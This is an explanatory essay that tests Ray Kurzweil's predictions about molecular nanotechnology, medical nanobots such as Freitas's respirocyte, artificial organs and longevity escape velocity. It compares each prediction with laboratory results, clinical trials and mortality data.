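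The hardest of the six obstacles to overcome may be controlling what enters the assembler. It must keep out stray water and oxygen, which would react with its exposed parts, while continually taking in raw material and delivering products. Supporters point to the pumps in cell membranes as a precedent, but those pumps let some wrong molecules through, and a dry assembler might not tolerate such errors as a cell can.

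In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Robert Freitas and Merkle (2008) called such problems "research challenges, not showstoppers". They wrote that most tiny diamonds keep their structure if other atoms cap the surface, and that experiments had shown extremely low friction between surfaces whose atoms do not line up. They added that nobody had yet done intense research on diamond-like machinery. These are fair replies about single surfaces, but a working assembler would need all the solutions at once, and their letter described no way of letting materials in.

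Freitas also had a plan for building a desktop nanofactory. As the Lifeboat Foundation presents it, the work would take about 16 years and $900 million, but could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much. By the end of the first five years, a tool was supposed to place carbon at a chosen position on diamond.

The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review of the federal nanotechnology programme, took neither side. Its committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that many of the central ideas lacked experiments. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such factories would eventually reach. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, a visionary piece of engineering about devices that nobody could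 yet build. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

The committee saw no basic physical barrier to patterning surfaces at the scale of atoms. It estimated that industry would reach that scale in about 40 years, or around 2046, if the smallest features in chip factories kept halving every five years. That is the same rate Kurzweil gave in his 2003 essay, a fourfold reduction per decade. At that rate, ordinary chipmaking would reach atomic precision about a year after the date he predicted for the Singularity.

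### What laboratories can make

In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that "full molecular nanotechnology" would arrive around 2025, as Jones recalls in *The slow road to digital matter*. It did not arrive. Several narrower techniques now give control over single atoms or molecules, each with different strengths.

| Technique | Size and precision | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving atoms with a probe | One chlorine atom per bit of data | About 10 minutes to write 64 bits | Software skips damaged patches of the surface |
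| Hydrogen lithography | Pixels 0.77 nanometres wide | Around 10 nanometres of line a second | About 37% of sites fail to capture a single phosphorus atom |
| DNA origami | Shapes about 100 nanometres across, with 6-nanometre detail | Billions of copies in hours | 5% to 52% of copies lack a given strand, depending on its position |
| AI-designed proteins | Often within 0.1 nanometres of the design | Bacteria add up to about 20 amino acids a second | Up to 90% of designs fail, depending on the target |

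A scanning tunnelling microscope has a needle that ends in a single atom. Don Eigler of IBM used one in 1989 to drag 35 xenon atoms into the shape of the company's logo. In 2016 a group at Delft in the Netherlands slid chlorine atoms across copper to make a one-kilobyte memory, and stored part of Feynman's lecture in it. The writing speed works out at around one atom every ten seconds, some ten billion times slower than the rate Smalley assumed. The memory had to stay at about −196 °C. The atoms formed a flat pattern, so this method does not build solid objects.

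Hydrogen lithography makes sturdier patterns. Researchers cover a silicon crystal with a single layer of hydrogen, then use a current from the needle to knock off chosen atoms. Other chemicals react only with the bare spots. Joseph Lyding's group in Illinois developed the method in the 1990s, and Australian physicists later used it to place single phosphorus atoms in silicon. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an 11-qubit quantum processor that stores information in phosphorus atoms placed this way.

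The failure rate in the table comes from Jeffrey Ivie and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, who found in 2021 that even a perfectly drawn site captured exactly one phosphorus atom only about 63% of the time. A group at the University of Alberta can correct some mistakes in the hydrogen pattern by putting atoms back. Speed is a bigger obstacle. A single needle drawing 10 nanometres a second would need about 4,000 years to cover a square millimetre. Using many needles at once could shorten that time, but the method would still be limited to patterning silicon with a handful of chemicals.

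So far, mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense has achieved only single reactions. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a microscope needle to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, stripping iodine from two molecules, pushing the remaining carbon rings together and joining them. In 2003 a group in Osaka used mechanical force alone to remove a silicon atom from a surface and put one back. More recently, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that holds patents by Freitas and Merkle, attached specially made molecules to a surface and used them to pull hydrogen atoms off a probe. The reactive end of each molecule resembles the tip that Drexler had designed decades earlier, so one of his tools works, and the "sticky fingers" problem is not universal. However, the experiment removed atoms, and an assembler would have to add billions of them in three dimensions.

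DNA origami uses self-assembly instead of a robot arm. Paul Rothemund of Caltech showed in 2006 that about 200 short strands of DNA could fold one long strand into a chosen shape, such as a smiling face. Random motion brings the strands together, so billions of copies form at once in a test tube. Researchers have since built hinges, boxes and rotary motors. In 2017 a group that included Nadrian Seeman, the founder of the field, got DNA tiles to copy a pattern, producing more than seven million copies in 24 cycles. Drexler needed this kind of exponential growth, but the researchers had to supply ready-made tiles and run each cycle by hand or machine. The products are made of DNA, with other molecules attached where designers want them.

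Proteins can do more varied chemistry, and AI has made them much easier to design. Depending on the target, 10% to 100% of the tested designs from BindCraft, a program published in 2025, bound as intended. David Baker's laboratory in Seattle has designed working enzymes from scratch. Bacteria can then make the designed proteins in quantity, using their own ribosomes. A ribosome is the closest thing to a programmable assembler that anyone can use, though it makes only chains of amino acids. It puts in a wrong amino acid roughly once in several thousand steps, an error rate that is low enough for a protein a few hundred units long but far too high for a machine with a billion parts.

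Drexler himself suggested in 2003 that engineers begin this way, by building molecular machines in solution and using them to gain control over harder materials. Jones does not see how anyone could get from soft, wet machines to stiff, dry ones, because the two need incompatible surroundings and different design principles. Kurzweil expects AI to speed up the engineering. It has already done so for proteins, where programs could learn from more than 200,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century. Nobody has a comparable collection of measured reactions between diamond and a moving tip, so an AI would first have to work from simulations or run many slow experiments.

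## Nanobots in the bloodstream and the redesigned body

Kurzweil wanted nanobots to take over the work of most human organs, after which people could do without the organs. In *Human Body Version 2.0*, Kurzweil (2003) went through the body one system at a time, starting with digestion. He proposed separating eating from nutrition, just as people have largely separated sex from reproduction. Digestion evolved when the next season might bring famine, so the body stores every spare calorie. In rich countries, this now contributes to obesity, diabetes and heart disease.

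### From the stomach to the skeleton

Drugs would first block the absorption of excess calories. Nanobots in the gut and blood would then pick out the nutrients a person needed, order more over a personal wireless network and let the rest pass through. Later, people would wear a "nutrient garment", such as a belt or undershirt, full of nanobots that carried nutrients in through the skin, while other nanobots carried waste out. People could then eat purely for pleasure, and eventually they would not need a stomach or bowel. Kurzweil expected most people to wait for version 2.1 or 2.2 before giving up their digestive system.

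Kurzweil's predictions about blood relied on designs by Robert Freitas. Artificial platelets would stop bleeding up to 1,000 times faster than natural ones. Artificial white cells called microbivores would download software for each infection and clear it hundreds of times faster than antibiotics. If the new blood cells could also propel themselves, nobody would need a heart to pump them. Nanobots would replace the lungs by supplying oxygen and removing carbon dioxide, the glands by delivering hormones, and the kidneys by filtering the blood.

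This leaves the skeleton, skin, sex organs, mouth and upper oesophagus, and brain. Kurzweil kept the skin and mouth because people enjoy using them, though he expected tougher artificial materials to improve on skin. Interlocking nanobots would gradually replace the skeleton from within, and other nanobots would work in the capillaries of the brain.

Kurzweil wrote that the nutrient technology "should be reasonably mature by the 2020s". With three years of the decade left, nobody has built even a prototype of a nutrient nanobot. People who cannot eat still depend on intravenous feeding, as they did in 2003. Successful drugs such as semaglutide have changed the treatment of obesity, but they work mainly by reducing appetite, whereas he had hoped people would eat whatever they liked.

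The garment would also have to move a lot of material. An adult needs about 2,000 kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in 500 grams of sugar. If each nanobot carried one cubic micrometre of sugar (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), getting that much through the skin would take more than 300 trillion loads a day, or about four billion every second.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil added a version 3.0 of the human body for the 2030s and 2040s. People would have molecular manufacturing built into their bodies and could change their physical form at will, as they change an avatar in virtual reality. This forecast is not yet due, but it depends on a general assembler.

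*A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), an extract from Kurzweil's latest book, is more cautious than his earlier version and does not propose removing the heart. He predicts that medical nanorobots will arrive in the 2030s as the third of his four bridges to a longer life. He observes that most major organs, apart from the heart and brain, work by adding substances to the blood or removing them, so nanorobots that monitored and adjusted the blood could assist these organs or replace their function. He expects this to help overcome most disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s.

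### An artificial red cell

*Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2002) describes one of these devices in unusual detail, an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed in 1995 and 1996. It is a hollow diamond-like sphere one micrometre across, made from 18 billion atoms. Separate tanks inside it hold oxygen, carbon dioxide and water, with the gases at up to 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. Freitas calculated that the walls could withstand about a hundred times that pressure.

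The pumps, designed by Drexler, are wheels with pockets around the rim. Each pocket fits one kind of molecule. An oxygen pocket picks up a molecule from the blood, the wheel turns, and a rod pushes the molecule into the tank. Running the wheel backwards releases the gas. In the lungs a respirocyte would load oxygen and unload carbon dioxide, and elsewhere it would do the opposite. Sensors would measure the gases, a computer handling about 10,000 bits a second would control the pumps, and a doctor could send commands as pulses of sound. The water tank would adjust the device's buoyancy.

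| | Natural red cell | Respirocyte |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and size | Disc, 7.8 by 2.6 micrometres | Sphere, 1 micrometre |
| Oxygen molecules it can hold | About 1.1 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Oxygen molecules it can deliver | About 270 million | 1.5 billion |
| Number in the body | 28.5 trillion | 5.4 trillion to match natural blood, 954 trillion at most |

Freitas estimated that respirocytes would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as natural red cells. His other figures imply a ratio closer to a thousand, because a red cell normally releases only a quarter of its oxygen, while a respirocyte could release all of it. The ratio would be roughly 236 if red cells could also release all their oxygen.

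The claim about holding one's breath follows from the largest dose that Freitas thought safe, a litre of liquid that was half respirocytes:

954 × 10¹² devices × 1.51 × 10⁹ molecules each = 1.4 × 10²⁴ molecules of oxygen

At ordinary pressure, that is about 54 litres of gas. A resting adult uses a little under a quarter of a litre a minute, so the supply would last 3.8 hours. An all-out sprint at 4.5 litres a minute would use it up in 12 minutes. The carbon dioxide tanks matter just as much, because without them the gas would build up and poison the person long before the oxygen ran out.

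Kurzweil rounded these figures up to four hours and 15 minutes, respectively. In 2006 he said that people could achieve them by replacing 10% of their red cells, and he called such devices "circa 2020 scenarios". Replacing a tenth of the cells one for one would provide less than a minute of oxygen at rest, compared with about two hours from replacing a tenth of their volume.

Nobody has made a respirocyte or any of its pumps, and manufacturing the device would require an assembler. At the pace of the Delft group that wrote data with chlorine atoms, placing its 18 billion atoms would take about 5,700 years. In 2001 Freitas thought it might become possible to build such machines in 10 to 30 years, or between 2011 and 2031.

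Some of Freitas's engineering also looks optimistic. His respirocyte has twelve powerplants that burn glucose, each producing 0.3 picowatts (a picowatt is a trillionth of a watt). He wrote that one powerplant could fill an empty oxygen tank in ten seconds. It would supply 3 picojoules in that time, but compressing that much oxygen from its pressure in the lungs takes at least 50. All twelve together could do it in about 14 seconds, so the respirocyte might still work, but without the spare capacity he claimed.

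He also considered what would happen if all twelve powerplants in a device got stuck on. One faulty device would release 7.3 picowatts of heat, which the blood would easily absorb. If a software error caused the same fault in all 954 trillion devices, they would release about 7 kilowatts, roughly seventy times the heat of a resting body, until they ran out of fuel.

### Swimming through syrup

Water resists a micrometre-sized robot much as thick syrup would resist a person. Engineers measure this with the Reynolds number, which compares the effect of inertia with that of viscosity:

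Re = ρvL / η

Here ρ is the liquid's density, v the swimmer's speed, L its length and η the liquid's viscosity. The number is about a million for a human swimmer. For a one-micrometre robot moving at 30 micrometres a second, a typical speed for a bacterium, it is about 0.00003. Once its motor stopped, such a robot would coast for only a fraction of an atom's width. In 1977 the physicist Edward Purcell explained that a swimmer which opens and closes like a scallop makes no net progress at this scale, because each closing stroke cancels the opening one. Bacteria avoid this problem by rotating a corkscrew-shaped tail.

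Robots could drift with the blood while the heart pumped it, but replacing the heart is much harder because the robots would have to propel themselves. According to *Chemical Power Variability among Microscopic Robots in Blood Vessels* (2024), blood takes about a minute to travel from the lungs, around the body and back. If that loop is two metres long, a robot swimming at a bacterium's speed would take more than 18 hours. To finish in a minute, it would have to swim about a thousand times faster, which would require about 10 picowatts to overcome drag. Bacteria turn only about 2% of their motor power into forward motion, so an equally inefficient robot would need around 500 picowatts.

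That is far more than the blood can readily supply. Hogg and Freitas (2009), in *Chemical Power for Microscopic Robots in Capillaries*, modelled robots about a micrometre across that gathered on capillary walls and burned glucose. Each could produce up to several tens of picowatts if it used all the oxygen reaching its surface. With an onboard oxygen tank, it could produce short bursts 100 to 1,000 times stronger, but a robot replacing the heart would have to run continuously.

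The blood's oxygen supply also limits the number of robots. A few would barely affect it, but a trillion drawing 50 picowatts each would use 50 watts, about half of what a resting body uses. Oxygen would be lowest just before the blood returned to the lungs.

### Why nanobots cannot use Wi-Fi

Kurzweil expected nanobots to communicate over a wireless network. An efficient antenna must be roughly as long as the waves it sends, and Wi-Fi waves are several centimetres long. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) calculated that a one-micrometre antenna would use about 200 picowatts to send out a hundred-billionth of a picowatt, a signal too weak for even a neighbouring nanobot to detect. Shorter waves suit a small antenna better, but tissue absorbs them, and visible light travels only about 40 micrometres through it.

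Getting messages in is much easier. Freitas estimated that radio signals from outside could deliver up to a million bits a second. The same waves could carry power, although *Nanomedicine, Volume I* puts the maximum safe intensity at 100 watts per square metre, or 100 picowatts per square micrometre.

Many engineers favour terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light, for messages between robots. *In-body Bionanosensor Localization for Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives their range in blood and tissue as a few millimetres. Canovas-Carrasco, Asorey-Cacheda and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Applicability of Terahertz Flow-guided Nano-Networks for Medical Applications*, therefore called a direct link from a drifting device to one outside the body "unachievable". They proposed a relay in which a fixed sensor would pass a warning to a device floating past, which would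 later transmit it to a larger receiver on a vein near the skin. Delivery would take at least two trips around the body. That could work for an early warning of infection, but not for rapid two-way communication.

Sound may suit nanobots better. Hogg and Freitas (2012), in *Acoustic Communication for Medical Nanorobots*, calculated that micrometre-sized robots could use ultrasound to exchange about 10,000 bits a second across a tenth of a millimetre. To communicate outside the body, the robots would still need a chain of relays, some of them about a tenth of a millimetre wide and fixed in the tissue. Hogg and Freitas said that making such robots was "beyond current technology".

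### Staying in the blood and getting out again

Proteins coat almost any foreign particle within seconds of its entering the blood, which helps immune cells called macrophages, especially in the liver and spleen, recognise and swallow it. Macrophages readily take in objects between one and three micrometres across, the size of many proposed nanobots. In 2016 Stefan Wilhelm, Warren Chan and colleagues reviewed ten years of attempts to send nanoparticles to tumours in animals and found that a median of only 0.7% of the injected dose arrived. Coating the particles beforehand can delay capture, but some patients develop antibodies against the most common coating.

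Foreign surfaces can also make blood clot. *Toward Location-aware In-body Terahertz Nanonetworks with Energy Harvesting* (2021) assumes devices about five micrometres wide, similar to red cells, mainly to avoid this. Small size alone may not prevent clotting. People with mechanical heart valves usually take anticoagulants for life because of a few square centimetres of artificial surface, whereas Freitas's largest dose of respirocytes would expose the blood to about 3,000 square metres. He cited early tests in which diamond-like surfaces provoked little reaction, but nobody has tested anything close to that much surface in blood.

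Freitas's design included a way to remove the respirocytes. A doctor would pass the patient's blood through a centrifuge and use sound to signal the respirocytes to match the density of the plasma. The natural cells would move outwards while the respirocytes stayed suspended, and a filter would then catch the respirocytes. A broken respirocyte might not adjust its density, and one inside a macrophage in the liver would never reach the centrifuge. The kidneys could not remove respirocytes either, because they filter out only particles smaller than about 6 nanometres. Kurzweil suggested instead that nanobots could slip out through the skin "in clever ways", which he did not describe.

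### The nearest real devices

Kurzweil has often argued that early nanobots already exist. In a talk for Big Think, he cited about 50 animal experiments with "blood cell size" devices, including one that had cured type 1 diabetes in rats. The rat device was a capsule containing insulin-producing pancreatic islets. Its seven-nanometre pores let insulin out and kept antibodies out. An islet is a cluster of around a thousand cells, so a capsule holding even one would be far larger than a blood cell. The rat device also had no computer or moving parts.

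Devices folded from DNA come closer to Kurzweil's description. In 2018 Suping Li and colleagues in China and Arizona rolled a 90 by 60 nanometre sheet of DNA into a tube, with the clotting enzyme thrombin inside. The strands holding the tube shut came apart on contact with a protein found on the blood vessels of tumours. The thrombin then blocked those vessels and starved the tumour. In mice with melanoma, median survival rose from about 20 days to 45. In 2024 a Swedish team reported another design, which exposed a cell-killing pattern of molecules only in acidic surroundings like those of a tumour. It reduced breast tumours in mice by up to 70%.

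These devices can sense and act, and each follows one fixed rule that its designers built into its shape. In 2014 an Israeli group injected several kinds of DNA device into cockroaches. The devices could open or close one another, so combinations of them worked as logic gates. This was a simple form of computing and communication, but it depended on molecules bumping into each other, and nobody could send the devices new instructions.

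Magnets give researchers more control. *After Swiss Scientists Injected ‘Repair’ Microrobots into the Injured Spinal Cords* (Plain, 2026) describes robots made at ETH Zurich from living nerve-forming cells and magnetic nanoparticles. Magnetic fields guided the robots to a spinal cord injury, then made the particles stimulate the cells electrically. Treated zebrafish and mice moved better within days. *Scientists invent tiny robots that may dissolve blood clots 10 times faster* (Atkinson, 2026) reports promising animal tests of oblong robots that tumble through blood vessels to help break up clots.

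Other microrobots use living cells that swim. *Magnetically Guided Endothelial BioBots* (2025) describes earlier algae-based robots that carried the cancer drug doxorubicin to lung tumours. Researchers in San Diego tested that approach in mice, delivering the algae through the windpipe. The treated mice survived a median of 37 days, compared with 27 for untreated mice.

Many magnetic robots are far bigger than cells. A spinning robot from Stanford is millimetres across. Wu, Leanza and colleagues called it the fastest untethered magnetic robot in tubes in *Magnetic Milli-spinner for Robotic Endovascular Surgery* (2024). A soft robot from Singapore, 4.4 millimetres long, can crawl over organs, cut, inject drugs, heat tissue and take biopsies (Открытые системы, *Микрохирургический робот размером с зерно выполняет пять функций*, 2026). In all these cases, people and machines outside the body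 do the navigating.

The human evidence for magnetic guidance is older and involves simpler particles. In a German trial published in 1996, doctors gave 14 patients with advanced cancer a drug attached to magnetic particles and held magnets near their tumours. The particles reached the tumour in about half of the patients. The trial mainly tested safety, so it could not show whether guidance helped patients live longer.

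Lipid nanoparticles have gone much further in people. These are balls of fatty molecules, roughly 100 nanometres across, that carry genetic material into cells. Acid inside the cell changes the electric charge of some of the fats, which helps release the genetic material. In a trial of 225 people with an inherited disease in which a liver protein damages the nerves, patisiran, a drug carried by these particles, lowered the protein by about 80%. After 18 months, nerve damage had eased slightly on average in the treated group and become much worse in the placebo group. US regulators approved the drug in 2018. The particles needed no steering because the body naturally sends fatty particles to the liver.

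| Device | Tested in | Senses | Computes | Communicates | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA devices | Mice, cockroaches | Yes | One fixed rule | Only by touching each other | Yes |
| Magnetic microrobots | Fish, mice and other animals | Usually no | No | Receive magnetic commands | Yes |
| Lipid nanoparticles | People | Acidity only | No | No | Yes |
| Penn and Michigan robot | Laboratory liquid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Swims |

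The robot in the last row has all four abilities Kurzweil wants, but it is too large for capillaries. Marc Miskin at the University of Pennsylvania and David Blaauw at the University of Michigan announced it in December 2025. It measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres and carries a computer, temperature sensors and solar cells. It swims by pushing on the surrounding liquid with an electric field, and it reports a temperature by wiggling in a pattern that researchers read through a microscope.

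This robot is the best available guide to how far engineers still have to go. If it shrank at Kurzweil's rate of 5.6-fold per decade, its longest side would not match the width of a red blood cell until about 2046. Its solar cells supply around 75,000 picowatts, more than a thousand times what Hogg and Freitas expected a robot to get from the blood, and they would have no light to power the robot deep inside the body.

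### A pancreas on the arm

Kurzweil's best example of a machine replacing an organ is the artificial pancreas, which does not use nanobots. In an interview with IT World Canada from around 2004, he said that one was already in clinical trials, with a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a computer all inside the patient's body. He said nanobots were about 20 years away. Two decades later, the artificial pancreas is an ordinary medical product, but people wear it outside the body.

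A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. A program predicts the level and sets how much insulin a pump delivers. In 2016, American regulators approved the first system that adjusted insulin automatically. In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, published in 2019, glucose stayed in the healthy range 71% of the time for those using a newer system, up from 61%. The comparison group, who used a sensor and pump without automatic control, stayed at 59%.

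In StarTalk's *Could We Someday Live Forever?*, Kurzweil said that he had lived with diabetes for 40 years and was about to get a patch that would release insulin "just like your pancreas". He added that people would eventually be able to replace all their organs with much safer devices. The trial succeeded in automating control, but its result does not support a claim that strong. Insulin pumped under the skin acts more slowly than insulin from a pancreas, and most users still have to tell the system when they eat. A healthy pancreas keeps glucose in range almost all the time. It also makes other hormones and digestive enzymes, which the device does not replace.

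The programme's host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, suggested that doctors might repair the organ instead. Recent results favour his suggestion. In 2025 the company Vertex reported that 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after an infusion of islet cells grown from stem cells, although they had to take drugs to stop their immune systems attacking the cells. Vertex also tried enclosing such cells in a protective device, the approach that Kurzweil saw succeed in rats and expected to work in people. The company abandoned the device in 2025 because the enclosed cells made too little insulin.

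## Ending ageing: the four bridges and longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil expects a series of treatments for ageing rather than a single cure. Each treatment would keep people alive until a better one arrives, and he calls the stages bridges. He and Terry Grossman, a doctor with a longevity clinic in Colorado, described three of them in their 2004 book *Fantastic Voyage*. Kurzweil later added a fourth.

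The first bridge is what people can do now, such as exercising, eating well and treating disease early. This has to keep them reasonably healthy until they reach the second bridge, biotechnology, which for Kurzweil now mainly means treatments that AI helps to find. In the extract from his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicted that the discoveries of the 2020s would not cure ageing but would keep many people alive until medical nanorobots, the third bridge, arrived in the 2030s. The nanorobots would have to maintain the body until the mid-2040s, when people could back up their minds, the fourth bridge.

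Kurzweil is 78. At present death rates, an American man of that age can expect to live about ten more years, which would take him to 2036. He predicts that nanorobots will largely overcome ageing by the end of the 2030s, when he would be 91, so biotechnology, the second bridge, has to keep him alive a few years past the average. That is quite possible, but if the nanorobots came twenty years late, biotechnology would have to do what Kurzweil says it cannot do alone.

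### Kurzweil's own first bridge

Kurzweil's father died of heart disease at 58, and doctors diagnosed Kurzweil with type 2 diabetes at 35. He responded with a very low-fat diet, which he described in a 1993 book, and later with supplements. He and Grossman published their second book together, *Transcend*, in 2009. They also sold supplements under their own names, so they had a commercial interest in their advice.

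In his 2005 book, Kurzweil said he took 250 supplements a day and had about six intravenous treatments a week. Wired reported 180 to 210 pills a day in 2008, the Financial Times about 100 in 2015, and the Guardian about 80 in 2024. He also wrote in 2005 that tests at Grossman's clinic had put his biological age at 40 when he was 56. Scientists have no agreed test of biological age, so this result does not show that his programme worked. According to the book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to rejuvenate him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, but nobody has shown that it can.

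No trial has tested a programme like Kurzweil's, and trials of single supplements have mostly disappointed. In VITAL, an American trial, nearly 26,000 people took vitamin D, fish oil or placebos for about five years. Neither supplement reduced cancer or major heart problems overall. A 2012 Cochrane review of 78 antioxidant trials found no benefit to survival, and slightly more deaths among people taking beta-carotene or vitamin E. In a 2024 analysis that followed 390,000 healthy Americans for more than twenty years, those who took a daily multivitamin did not live longer. In the COSMOS trials, however, multivitamins modestly improved older people's memory. Supplements also help people who lack a particular nutrient, but that does not justify taking 80 pills a day.

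Kurzweil's most impressive results come from prescription medicine. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he said that the drug Repatha had lowered his LDL, or "bad", cholesterol to 10, and that this showed he had no plaque in his arteries. A cholesterol test cannot show that, although LDL that low does reduce the risk of new plaque. In a trial of 27,564 people with heart disease, Repatha reduced heart attacks, strokes and related problems by 15% over about two years, but did not reduce deaths. In NPR's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?*, Kurzweil said he had "actually overcome" heart disease and diabetes, the latter with an external artificial pancreas, but it would be more accurate to say that he controls them.

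Repatha is a good example of the second bridge, because researchers developed it from a discovery about a gene. They linked the gene to high cholesterol in 2003, and regulators approved the drug in 2015, which was fast for the industry.

Kurzweil told the Guardian in 2024 that if the bridges fail, his fallback is to have his body frozen, and he has long had an arrangement with Alcor, an American cryonics company. In 2023 researchers in Minnesota cooled rat kidneys to a glass-like state, stored them for up to 100 days, rewarmed them and transplanted them into rats, which survived on them. But a rat kidney weighs about a gram, and a human brain weighs more than a thousand times as much. In the 1950s Audrey Smith and James Lovelock revived hamsters that they had cooled to just below 0 °C, with much of the water in their bodies turned to ice. Nobody has revived a person, or any other fully grown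 mammal, from the far lower temperatures that cryonics companies use.

### What escape velocity means

The idea of longevity escape velocity came from David Gobel, co-founder of the Methuselah Foundation, a charity that supports research on ageing. In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) compared ageing to falling off a cliff with a jet pack. A little thrust only delays the landing, but enough thrust carries the person away from the ground.

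To state the condition exactly, let e be the remaining life expectancy of a person aged a at time t, and let μ be the death rate at that age, or the share of people who die per year. Then ∂e/∂t is the rate at which e rises over time for people of the same age, for example from this year's 65-year-olds to next year's.

Without medical progress, a person who lives through a year uses up one year of life expectancy but gets a little back for having survived that year's risk of death. The part that comes back is μe. A person's remaining life expectancy therefore falls by 1 − μe a year, and it stops falling when progress makes up the difference:

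∂e/∂t ≥ 1 − μe

The US National Center for Health Statistics put remaining life expectancy at 65 at 19.7 years in 2024, and roughly 1.4% of Americans die in the year after they reach that age. This gives:

1 − (0.014 × 19.7) = 0.72

Life expectancy at 65 would therefore have to rise by 0.72 years, or nearly nine months, every year. Kurzweil usually sets a slightly stricter standard of a full year. Figures from the US Social Security Administration, quoted by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, give a similar result at 60. A 60-year-old man can expect to live 21.79 more years and a 61-year-old man 21.04, so progress would have to add 0.75 years for men, and 0.83 for women.

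De Grey expressed the same condition in terms of death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If death rates at every age also fell by 10% a year, a person's own risk would stay the same as they got older. Medicine would have to make people one biological year younger every year to achieve this.

A person at escape velocity could still die at any time. If 65-year-olds' risk of death stayed at 1.4% a year permanently, they would live about another 71 years on average (1 ÷ 0.014), and half would die within 50 years. Kurzweil acknowledges this in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), noting that a 20-year-old with decades of life expectancy could die in an accident the next day.

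Average life expectancy at birth is a different measure. It rises when fewer infants die, even if a 65-year-old's chances stay the same. Escape velocity concerns the remaining years of people already alive, and it requires continuing gains. A single treatment that added five years would raise their remaining life expectancy once, after which it would start to fall again.

De Grey thought progress could continue because each treatment would give scientists time to develop the next. He proposed seven kinds of therapy to repair the molecular and cellular damage that builds up with age. If the first versions lengthened healthy life by 30%, people would gain about 20 years, during which scientists could improve the therapies. He expected effective human treatments to take at least 25 years to develop, and possibly 100. He also thought that with about $100 million a year, researchers would have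 a good chance of learning within ten years how to treble the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through life. He never got that much funding, and researchers had not achieved this after ten years. In 2021 he estimated a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036.

### Kurzweil's changing date

| Source | Date for escape velocity | Who would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 interview | By about 2011 | People in general |
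| 2016 interview with Playboy | Around 2029 | People in general |
| StarTalk, before the 2024 book | 2029 | People "in touch with the technology" |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Around 2030 | The "most diligent and informed people" |
| Science Friday, 2024 | 2029 to 2035 | People in general |
| *Ray Kurzweil*, 2025 | Around 2032 | People who follow the science carefully |
| Gefen, 2026 | Around 2032 | People in general |

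Kurzweil's first date for longevity escape velocity was wrong by at least fifteen years. Since 2016 he has been more consistent, moving the date by about three years while the time left has shrunk from thirteen years to about six. But he limits the forecast to diligent and informed people, which makes it harder to check because nobody publishes life expectancy for that group.

He has been more definite about ageing as a whole. He told BBC Science Focus that "we're going to solve ageing in the next 5 to 10 years", and explained that the chance of dying would no longer rise with age, which is de Grey's condition.

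### Do people get back four months a year?

Kurzweil says that scientific progress already gives people back about four months for every year they live. In 2025 he added that this applied to those who were diligent about health care and nutrition.

The figure is much too high for Americans in general. Their life expectancy at 65 rose from 17.6 years in 2000 to 19.7 in 2024, a gain of about one month a year. The yearly gain would have to grow more than eightfold by 2032 to reach the nine months needed for escape velocity.

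Richer people offer a rough test of his claim about diligence, since they tend to smoke less and get better care. In 2016 the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues used American tax and death records to show that life expectancy for the richest 5% rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 years for women between 2001 and 2014. That is a little over two months a year for men and nearly three for women, closer to Kurzweil's figure but still short of it.

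His own numbers also don't show the exponential growth he expects. Four months is about 120 days, hardly an increase on the more than a hundred days a year he claimed in 2001.

Conversely, a single good year can overstate long-term progress. American life expectancy at birth rose by 0.6 years in 2024, but much of that gain came from fewer deaths from drug overdoses and Covid-19, so it largely reversed an earlier decline.

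Kurzweil often cites a longer trend. He told StarTalk that life expectancy was 48 in 1900, and it is now close to 80. Most of that increase came from saving children and young adults. Americans aged 65 could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and can expect nearly 20 today. That is an average gain of about 23 days a year, which has risen since 2000 to only about a month a year.

### What the mortality data show

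S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, has argued for decades that life expectancy will not keep rising quickly. In 2024 he and three colleagues published an analysis in *Nature Aging* of eight countries with very long-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They examined whether any of these populations had achieved "radical life extension", defined as a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years per year, between 1990 and 2019. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity news site Lifespan.io, gains had slowed markedly since 1990 and had almost stopped in the United States even before the pandemic.

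Life expectancy at birth in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period, 24 Kanal reports. That is 2.7 months per calendar year, still below Kurzweil's four. The researchers estimated that 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently in these populations would live to 100. The estimates were highest for Hong Kong, at 12.8% for girls and 4.4% for boys.

Each extra year also becomes harder to gain. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require about 20% fewer deaths at every age, and raising men's from 82 to 83 would require 9.5% fewer. Once most people survive to old age, preventing a death usually adds only a few years, because another disease soon kills the person. For the same reason, curing cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy.

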